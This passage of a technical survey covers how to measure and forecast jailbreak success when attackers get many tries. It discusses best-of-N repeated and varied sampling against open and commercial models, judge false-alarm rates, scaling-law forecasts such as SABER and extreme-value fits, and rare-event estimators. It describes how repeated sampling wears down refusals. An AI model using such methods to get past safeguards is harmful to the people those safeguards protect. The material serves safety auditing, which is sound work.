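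A single model's results can also differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts against an assistant running Opus 4.6 also failed. If those attempts were independent draws from one distribution, we could be 95% confident that p, the probability of success per attempt, was below 1 in 2,000. Willison warned that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

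### The same wording, 10,000 times

An attacker can succeed without varying the request at all, as the experiment by Angell and colleagues with 313 unchanged StrongREJECT requests showed. The full results for the five open models were:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
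| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more requests than Qwen, and it finished ten points higher. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, likewise found that rankings can change when testers sample several responses, and that tests with a single greedy response overstate how well models resist attack.

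Repeating the same prompt works less well than randomly varying it. With 500 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 24% of requests using variations, about 3.5 times their success rate when they repeated the original wording.

### What one response per prompt can show

Suppose that model A always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to any prompt. An auditor who sends 313 prompts once each should expect about three harmful responses from either model. An attacker who can try each prompt 100 times would succeed on 1% of prompts with A and 63% with B. With 1,000 tries per prompt, the success rate would stay at 1% with A but rise to nearly 100% with B.

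Sampling one response per prompt is sensible for estimating the average p, because an auditor usually learns more from a new prompt than from repeating an old one. But it cannot distinguish A from B, and the five open models behaved more like B. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmless greedy response to 312 of the 313 requests, but the judge flagged a later response to at least 55 of those 312.

An auditor who wants ASR@10,000 for the 313 requests can run the attack, which takes at most 3.13 million queries and fewer if sampling for each request stops at the first harmful response. The result applies only to that attack and those requests. A guarantee for each prompt takes more queries. At the earlier ratio of 4.3 clean queries per attacker query, the auditor needs about 43,000 clean responses to show that an attacker with 10,000 tries has at most a 50% chance of success on a given prompt. For all 313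 prompts, that is about 13.5 million responses, before any correction for testing many prompts.

Developers rarely publish results for more than one number of attempts. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared how four developers reported on prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 in two other settings, while OpenAI gave a single score. Google and Meta published no results by number of attempts.

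### False alarms over thousands of tries

A judge that rarely errs on single responses can still misjudge many requests, because a request counts as broken if even one of its N responses is flagged. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^N. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that an f of 1% would make 39.5% of requests look broken after 50 tries, even if the model never responded harmfully. After 10,000 tries, an f of 0.01% would make 63% of requests look broken.

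If f were the same for every request, a rate of about 1 in 51,000 could produce Olmo-3-7B's entire 17.9% in the table of open models from false alarms. For Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 7,400. Few validation sets are large enough to rule out either rate. The differences between models are harder to explain by false alarms. The same judge scored all five models, so if it made mistakes equally often on each, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests on any of them. But a judge's error rate may vary between models, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

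Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with several judges, sending 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. The share of requests counted as broken depended on the judge. It was 50% for a larger language model following StrongREJECT's instructions, 80% for a trained classifier, and 100% for a check for missing refusal phrases. With a single response per request, all three automated methods had found no successes. One of the researchers also read the responses informally, without fixed criteria, and about 42% of the requests seemed to have at least one real success.

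*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* has the most thorough checks. Hughes and colleagues discarded flagged responses that were 50 words or shorter or mostly restated the request, then read the rest. If a reviewer rejected the response that had ended a run, the request counted as a failure, although more tries might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 curves at large N to this. The reported rates may therefore be too low for some models.

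*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. Many of them were harmless. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful), best-of-N had the lowest. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the harmful responses from the harmless ones. This does not mean that judges get half of all responses wrong, because the sample included only responses that one judge had already flagged.

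Multiplying by precision is also a rough correction, because it assumes each request has only one flagged response. If half of all flagged responses are harmful and errors are independent, a request with five flagged responses has a 97% chance of having at least one that is harmful. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

A tester also cannot rely on a precision figure from another study, because precision varies between judges and falls as harmful responses become rarer. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured a precision of 0.835 for a dedicated safety classifier and 0.81 to 0.94 for three general-purpose models acting as judges. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones has a precision of only 7%.

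### Guarded services and useful answers

The five open models had no filters, and nobody could suspend the researchers' accounts. Hughes and colleagues attacked commercial models, but switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because they reasoned that an attacker would do the same. They also tried Cygnet, a model that Gray Swan protects with circuit breakers and other, undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests with up to 6,000 tries each, and on 67% after the team changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user's message. Extra defences that hold against one attack can therefore fail against a slightly different one. None of these experiments measured how many tries a provider would allow before stopping the attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful queries often led to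 suspended accounts.

A response the judge scores as harmful may also be of little use. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant information as a success, even if incomplete, though they describe most successes as comprehensive. On Cygnet, 90% of the responses the judge flagged contained a notice that the defence had activated, usually after some harmful content had appeared. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* record whether the model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work. Angell and colleagues reprint a reply from Llama-3.1-8B that offers "general steps" for forging a passport, after a warning that this is illegal. The reply scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

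The attacker also has to find the useful response among thousands. At a precision of 7%, the attacker has to read about 14 flagged responses for each harmful one. Automated judging also costs money. When Hughes and colleagues attacked cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini, the judge accounted for about 95% of the total cost.

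## Predicting success at large budgets from small samples

Measuring ASR@10,000 directly on 159 requests takes up to 1.59 million queries, and few auditors would have the query budget to measure ASR@1,000,000. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict success at large budgets from about a hundred tries per request. Any such prediction assumes a rule for how the success rate grows beyond the measured number of tries.

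### Why success grows slowly when requests differ

For a single request with harm probability p, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. But in the best-of-N experiments, −log(ASR) for the whole set of requests fell only as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. In the best-of-N data on 159 harmful requests, and in similar data on language models solving 128 mathematics problems, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each request or problem and that the power law appeared only in the average across them.

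After N tries, an attacker has broken nearly every request whose chance of success per try, p, is well above 1/N, and almost none whose p is well below it. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many requests have a p of about 1/N or less. If the share of requests with p below 1 in 10,000 is half the share below 1 in 1,000, and the share keeps halving with each further tenfold drop in p, then each tenfold increase in N halves the unbroken share.

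Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large N, −log(ASR) falls in proportion to N^(−b) if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. Their account also covers an exception in the best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so the set contained no requests with a very small p to slow the rise.

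### The Beta model

The Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, is convenient for describing how the success probability p varies across requests. With parameters α and β, its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) and its mean is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more requests close to p = 0, and a larger β makes high values of p rarer.

To get the unbroken share after N tries, we average (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

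1 − ASR(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N × p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dp

B(α, β) is the Beta function, the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)^N only raises β by N, so the integral has an exact solution:

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

For large N, the unbroken share approximately follows a power law with exponent α. It is close to N^(−α) times the constant Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

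With α = 0.3 and β = 10, the mean p is 2.9%. The table compares this mixture with a set in which every request has that p.

| Tries per request | ASR with unequal requests | ASR if every p were 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 19% | 26% |
| 100 | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 75% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 87.5% | practically 100% |

In the mixture, half the requests have a p below 0.75%, and about 14% have a p below 1 in 10,000. An attacker who wants to break 95% of the requests needs about 210,000 tries per request, compared with about 100 if every request had the same p. The mixture is also realistic, since its success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries are within three percentage points of those Hughes and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

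### Forecasts from a hundred tries

The simplest forecast takes each request's observed success rate as its true p. A request that failed all 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the forecast treats it as unbreakable and comes out too low. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes an alternative, SABER, which counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable. The requests that broke a few times therefore help estimate how many of the others have a small p.

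SABER has three versions. The plug-in version puts the fitted α and β into the large-N formula. A second version fits a straight line to the measured success rates on logarithmic scales, much as Hughes and colleagues did. The anchored version, which was the most accurate in most tests, starts from the success rate measured at n tries and uses only α to extend it:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

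The researchers tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with every combination of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They sampled each request 10,000 times to find the true ASR@1,000, then tried to predict it from 100 of those samples. The anchored version had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast.

That is a large improvement, but the test was fairly easy. The forecast extended only ten times beyond the data, and in six of the 12 combinations the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12, a tendency acknowledged in the paper. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, overestimating the number of unbroken requests by about half. Underestimating the success rate is the more dangerous error for an auditor because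 it makes the model look safer than it is.

The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. From 200 tries per request, SABER predicted that breaking 95% of requests in three of the combinations would take 466, 382 and 197 tries. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, none of which is far beyond the 200 tries already made. Estimates further out become sensitive to small errors when α is small, because the predicted number of tries scales with the unbroken share raised to the power 1/α. At α = 0.3, an unbroken share that is 10% too high raises the predicted number of tries by 37%.

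An auditor with a fixed number of samples also has to choose between testing more requests and trying each request more times. With about 800 samples, ten tries on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 points. The error was about 3.4 points both with twenty tries on each of 40 requests and with five tries on each of 159.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also fit a Beta distribution to counts and explain why fitting a straight line works badly. The success rates at 10, 50 and 100 tries all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, but standard regression treats them as independent. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. In tests on AdvBench requests and on mathematics and programming problems, the straight-line fits often predicted success rates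 above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues give each new try to the request with the fewest successes so far. Easy requests help little in predicting success at large budgets, since per-try success rates of 25% and 75% both make success nearly certain within 20 tries. On synthetic data with one very hard request among many easy ones, this allocation clearly beat an equal split. On the real data, they found it hard to separate the benefit of the allocation from that of the better fit.

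### Disputes over the shape of the curve

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance, p, of breaking on each try, so it predicts that success will eventually reach 100%. That is wrong if a filter blocks some requests every time. The SABER paper suggests adding a share of requests, π, whose p is exactly zero, which makes the curve level off at 1 − π. But a small sample can hardly measure π, because a request with a p of one in a million has a 99.99% chance of not breaking in 100 tries and so looks like one that never breaks. When the researchers checked the fit of the plain Beta distribution, nine of the 12 combinations passed. The other three were borderline or had too many requests with a p near 0 or 1.

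Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that growth can switch from a power law to an exponential. In their model the unbroken share is proportional to

N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The constant ν plays the role of α, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest request has a p of 1 in 1,000, μ is about 0.001 and the exponential factor dominates after about a thousand tries. In their experiments, the results of attacks on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from the power law, while those on GPT-Turbo-4.5, which they describe as a stronger model, stayed close to it. They conclude that the outcome depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

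*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this explanation of the crossover. Biroli models p as log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising instead of settling at α. Consistent with this, the exponent Biroli measured on an open model rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 by somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off.

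Biroli attributes the crossover to an exponential to the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once an attacker has broken nearly everything else, the rest of the curve depends on that request alone. The curve for a single request is always exponential. To check this explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 AdvBench requests and found that the crossover came later in larger subsets. If the model had a fixed minimum p for all requests, adding requests should not keep postponing the crossover.

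This is good evidence for the random variations that Biroli used, but it leaves the question open for Halder and colleagues' attacks, which used prompts optimised against the model. Biroli's framework does not cover methods that search step by step for such prompts. A strong attack might actually raise the minimum p.

A judge's false alarms can also produce a crossover, because they make every request appear to have a minimum p. Biroli's crossover came at about 100 tries on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one judge. With a stricter judge, it had not appeared by 10,000 tries and was near 20,000 on the fitted curve. In a blind human audit, 14% of the responses the first judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge.

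Biroli also compared forecasts by fitting each curve to up to 100 variations per request and predicting the unbroken share at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the log-normal curve was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta curve. The log-normal curve was also more accurate with the stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit. But Biroli had sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as a direct test of 10,000 tries would need. The comparison therefore shows which curve has the better shape, but doesn't show that an auditor could get the same accuracy from a small sample. All five models in the study are open and have 3 to 9 billion parameters.

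### How far the curves part at a million tries

The choice of curve has little effect on predictions near the data but a large effect on predictions far from it. The table shows four curves that agree to within a percentage point at both 10 and 100 tries. They are illustrations calculated from the formulas above, not measurements.

| Assumed distribution of p | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@1,000,000 |
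|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta with α = 0.3, β = 10 | 19% | 52% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 20% of requests never break, the rest follow a Beta | 19% | 52% | 77% | 80% |
| The first Beta, plus a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm on every try | 19% | 52% | 95% | practically 100% |
| Log-normal | 19% | 52% | 98% | 99.996% |

On a benchmark of 159 requests, the first curve predicts that five will remain unbroken after a million tries, the second predicts 32, and the other two predict none. The log-normal curve predicts almost 900 times fewer unbroken requests than the plain Beta. An auditor with 100 tries per request could not reliably tell these curves apart, because ASR@100 on 159 requests varies by chance by about four percentage points.

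With 10,000 tries per request, the auditor could rule out some of the curves, because their predictions would then range from 77% to 98%. The third and fourth curves would still be close together.

### Forecasting the worst query among new ones

The methods so far keep a fixed list of requests and ask how many will break under more tries. Jones and colleagues ask how dangerous the worst query will be when a model receives many new queries that no one has tested. Their forecast has four steps:

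1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate each query's p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, and convert that score back into a probability.

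The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the tail of the highest values approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail is straight on this scale.

Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about −1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is a p of about 1.7%, far higher than that of any of the 1,000 test queries.

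Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a bell curve fitted to all the scores instead of only the top ten. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

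The researchers also forecast the chance that a model gives at least one harmful response when it answers each of n queries once, for n up to 500,000. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling responses and judging them. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other response that gives the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the test included only substances for which the highest p in a sample of 100 queries was below 0.5, and sampling at this rate takes at least a million responses.

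These predictions assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the method to work at billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

### Later tests of the extreme-value method

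In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic". They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, in eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from a test set of 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts, a deployment set only about eight times as large.

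They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in which queries are in the test set. With ten scores ranked in the usual way, this tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second is that the tail may curve away from a straight line, which can make the forecast either too high or too low.

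The third cause is a dangerous kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in use. The forecast is then too low because the top ten scores come only from ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecaster can fix this if the scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones. They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. An outside auditor cannot retrain the model, so they still have the original problem.

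Angell and colleagues had more success on an easier task. They used their 25 rewordings of each StrongREJECT request and estimated harm probabilities from judged responses instead of from one fixed sentence. Estimates from a random 30% of the rewordings reliably forecast the worst p among samples of the other 70%. But a random split puts versions of nearly every original request on both sides, so the result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests but not for new kinds of request.

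### Using a forecast in an audit

These forecasts need few queries because they rely on an assumed curve where the auditor has no measurements. A SABER forecast from 100 tries on each of 159 requests takes 15,900 queries. Showing with 95% confidence that an attacker with 10,000 tries has at most a 50% chance of success on each request would take nearly 7 million clean responses in total. The forecast uses about 1/430 as many queries, but it estimates the average success rate and does not give an upper confidence bound for any request.

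SABER's confidence interval covers only the sampling error in α, not the possibility that the Beta distribution is wrong. Sampling the same requests more times narrows the interval but does not necessarily correct the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues show that their fit approaches the best available Beta distribution as the number of samples grows, but that this distribution may still give the wrong success rate for the benchmark.

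An auditor can partly check the assumed curve by running many more tries on a random subset of requests. The auditor can also compare forecasts from several curves to see how much the result depends on the choice of curve. If all of them predict an unacceptable success rate, the auditor may not need the larger test.

Forecasts can also help allocate a testing budget. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Using the forecasts, they picked the option that found the more dangerous query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

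None of these methods covers an adaptive attacker, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. Each attack also needs its own forecast. In the SABER experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a higher success rate than random variations at a single try, but random variations had overtaken it by 15 tries.

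## Rare-event methods: estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

A forecast extends a curve beyond the data. Rare-event methods measure a small p directly, with fewer samples than plain sampling, in which the auditor draws responses from the model and counts the harmful ones. Among n responses, the number of harmful ones averages np and typically varies by about √(np), so the estimate of p has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Setting that error to ε and solving for n gives

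n ≈ 1/(p × ε²)

To estimate the probability p of a harmful response with a 10% relative error, the auditor needs to see about 100 harmful responses, however rare they are. That takes about a million samples if p is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if p is 1 in a billion.

Engineers and financial analysts have long used methods that estimate the probability of rare events with fewer samples. Wu and Hilton posed this estimation problem for language models in 2024, and several research groups published new methods in 2026.

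### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the auditor draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful responses more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

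The second sum is an average over responses drawn from the proposal, so the auditor samples n responses from the proposal, adds up the weights P(y)/Q(y) of the harmful ones and divides by n. As long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p.

Suppose that a model has only two possible harmful responses to a prompt, A and B:

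| Response | Probability in the original | Probability in the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response A | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful response B | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 |
| All harmless responses | 99.99% | 50% | 2 |

The true probability p of a harmful output is 1 in 10,000. About half the samples from the proposal distribution are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 0.0002, so the average over all samples is about 0.0001. A hundred samples give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs a million for the same error.

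The saving is this large because the proposal makes A and B more likely by the same factor, 5,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the estimator's variance into two parts. One depends on how rarely the proposal produces the event, and the other on how unevenly it raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. Unevenness is hard to avoid with language models. A model writes its response in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 1.1, a 100-token response has a weight of nearly 14,000.

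False alarms by the judge also become more damaging. In the example, a harmless response that the judge flags has a weight of 2, the same as 10,000 harmful responses combined. A single false alarm in 1,000 samples would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. But a weight that large is easy to notice, so a person can read the flagged responses with the largest weights first.

### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

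Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by altering the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They can adjust the strength of the alteration, blend in some of the original model's output, and switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens. The altered model rarely produces harmful output if it is too close to the original, but the importance weights become uneven if it is too different.

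The ideal proposal would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Nobody can build it directly because that requires knowing p, so Angell and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. They drew responses under many random settings and weighted the harmful ones as in the formula above. They then chose the settings that made those responses most probable, with larger-weight responses counting for more. They made this choice using 10% of the StrongREJECT prompts, then used one proposal per model for all 313 prompts.

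With 1,000 samples per prompt, importance sampling gave estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples on the five open models in the repeated-sampling experiment. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a harmful-response probability of about 1 in 10,000. With 500 plain samples at that probability, an auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response. Importance sampling also worked on two of the models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

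The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms. When p is 1 in 10,000, plain sampling finds an average of one harmful response per 10,000 responses, so the reference value is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts on which plain sampling found no harmful responses. Some of their estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and the experiment cannot confirm them.

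Yang and colleagues tested much smaller probabilities against reliable reference values. They train a copy of the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they need no starting examples of the event. Training uses a separate signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely.

The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of one chosen token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens, because that probability can be calculated accurately from the model's next-token probabilities. The rarest event had a probability of about 1 in a billion. For 50-token responses and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true value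 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. With training the proposal included, the method was about 950 times more efficient than plain sampling.

The efficiency gain was much smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When three chosen tokens all had to appear, in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling at a probability of 4 in a million. At 8 in 100,000, it was only slightly more than half as efficient. Harmful responses are probably closer to this case, since a model can word the same dangerous answer in many ways.

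### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as the last of several steps, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened:

p = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 samples are enough to estimate each step well.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on commercial models through their ordinary interfaces. They measured runaway output, meaning responses of at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the procedure was:

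1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below 878 tokens, until there are 1,000 again.
3. Keep the top 100 of the new set, all of at least 1,719 tokens, and repeat. The next cut-off was 8,118 tokens.
4. Count the responses in the final set that reach 20,000 tokens, which was 33.5% of them.

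The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, from 3,700 queries. With the same number of queries, plain sampling would find about one such response on average, and would find none 29% of the time. If the samples at each step were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match it. The actual reduction in queries is smaller because the samples aren't independent: each new prompt is a variation of an old one. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 queries gave an estimate of 1.3%.

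Splitting needs a score that shows progress towards the event. Response length works well, because a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens is closer to the target than one that produces 200. Harm is more difficult to use, because if the judge gives nearly every refusal a score of zero, there is no distinct top tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias the estimate even when the score is length.

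Their estimates also apply to an unusual set of prompts, generated by a fixed rule from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary. Replacing the small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Sonnet. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as the rates users would see. In four comparisons, the average splitting estimate agreed with plain sampling, but the researchers do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

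### Working with activations

Wu and Hilton's original problem did not include randomness in the model's responses. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it pick one chosen token.

Wu and Hilton used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. They also tried splitting each recorded activation into two parts and combining parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations yield a million combinations. According to Parulekar and Liu, the input search often finds nothing for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be.

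Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to a language model's activations. Each step keeps the activations closest to producing the chosen token and generates new ones near them. The new activations come from a statistical model fitted to typical activations, so errors in that model cause errors in the estimate. They tested the method on language models with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

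The methods were ranked by accuracy, not by samples saved. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could rank higher because it tended to overestimate. An auditor trying to avoid false reassurance might therefore prefer it. These results come from predicting one token in tiny models, which is very different from judging a full response.

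### Weighted Ensemble

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation. The method samples only from the original model but devotes more of its sampling effort to partial responses that look likely to turn harmful.

Suppose an auditor starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them after a few tokens. Of these, 990 look ordinary and ten look risky. The auditor copies responses in the risky group at random and drops some from the ordinary group until each group has 500. Each group keeps its total weight, so each risky response now has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of the risky responses end up harmful, and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful response is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, the auditor pauses and regroups the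 responses many times before they are complete.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the sampler groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a 33-million-parameter story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version of the sampler grouped partial stories by the model's activations at first and by a toxicity score later, and was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because a story's ending is hard to predict from its first few words.

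Even with the best grouping, a single run was unreliable. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.6 times p. The reference value came from 1,048,576 plain samples, of which only about 13 were toxic, so small differences between the methods' average errors mean little.

Liu and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For three categories with p between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average estimate from the activation-based version was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Each average covers only five runs, and the harmful responses were much more common than those that rare-event methods are meant for.

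### Choosing inputs that are likely to fail

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to inputs because failures on their mathematics templates cluster around particular values. The sampler first chooses all values equally often. Over ten rounds it shifts towards values that appeared in failed problems, and weights then correct the estimate for this shift.

The largest saving in samples was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template when the model answered each problem 16 times and only the majority answer counted. With four answers per problem on the same template, the factor was 1.06. Many savings were between one and five times. Majority voting removes random mistakes and leaves the systematic ones, which are the ones that cluster. Majority voting would not work for harmful responses, because one harmful answer matters even if the other 15 are refusals.

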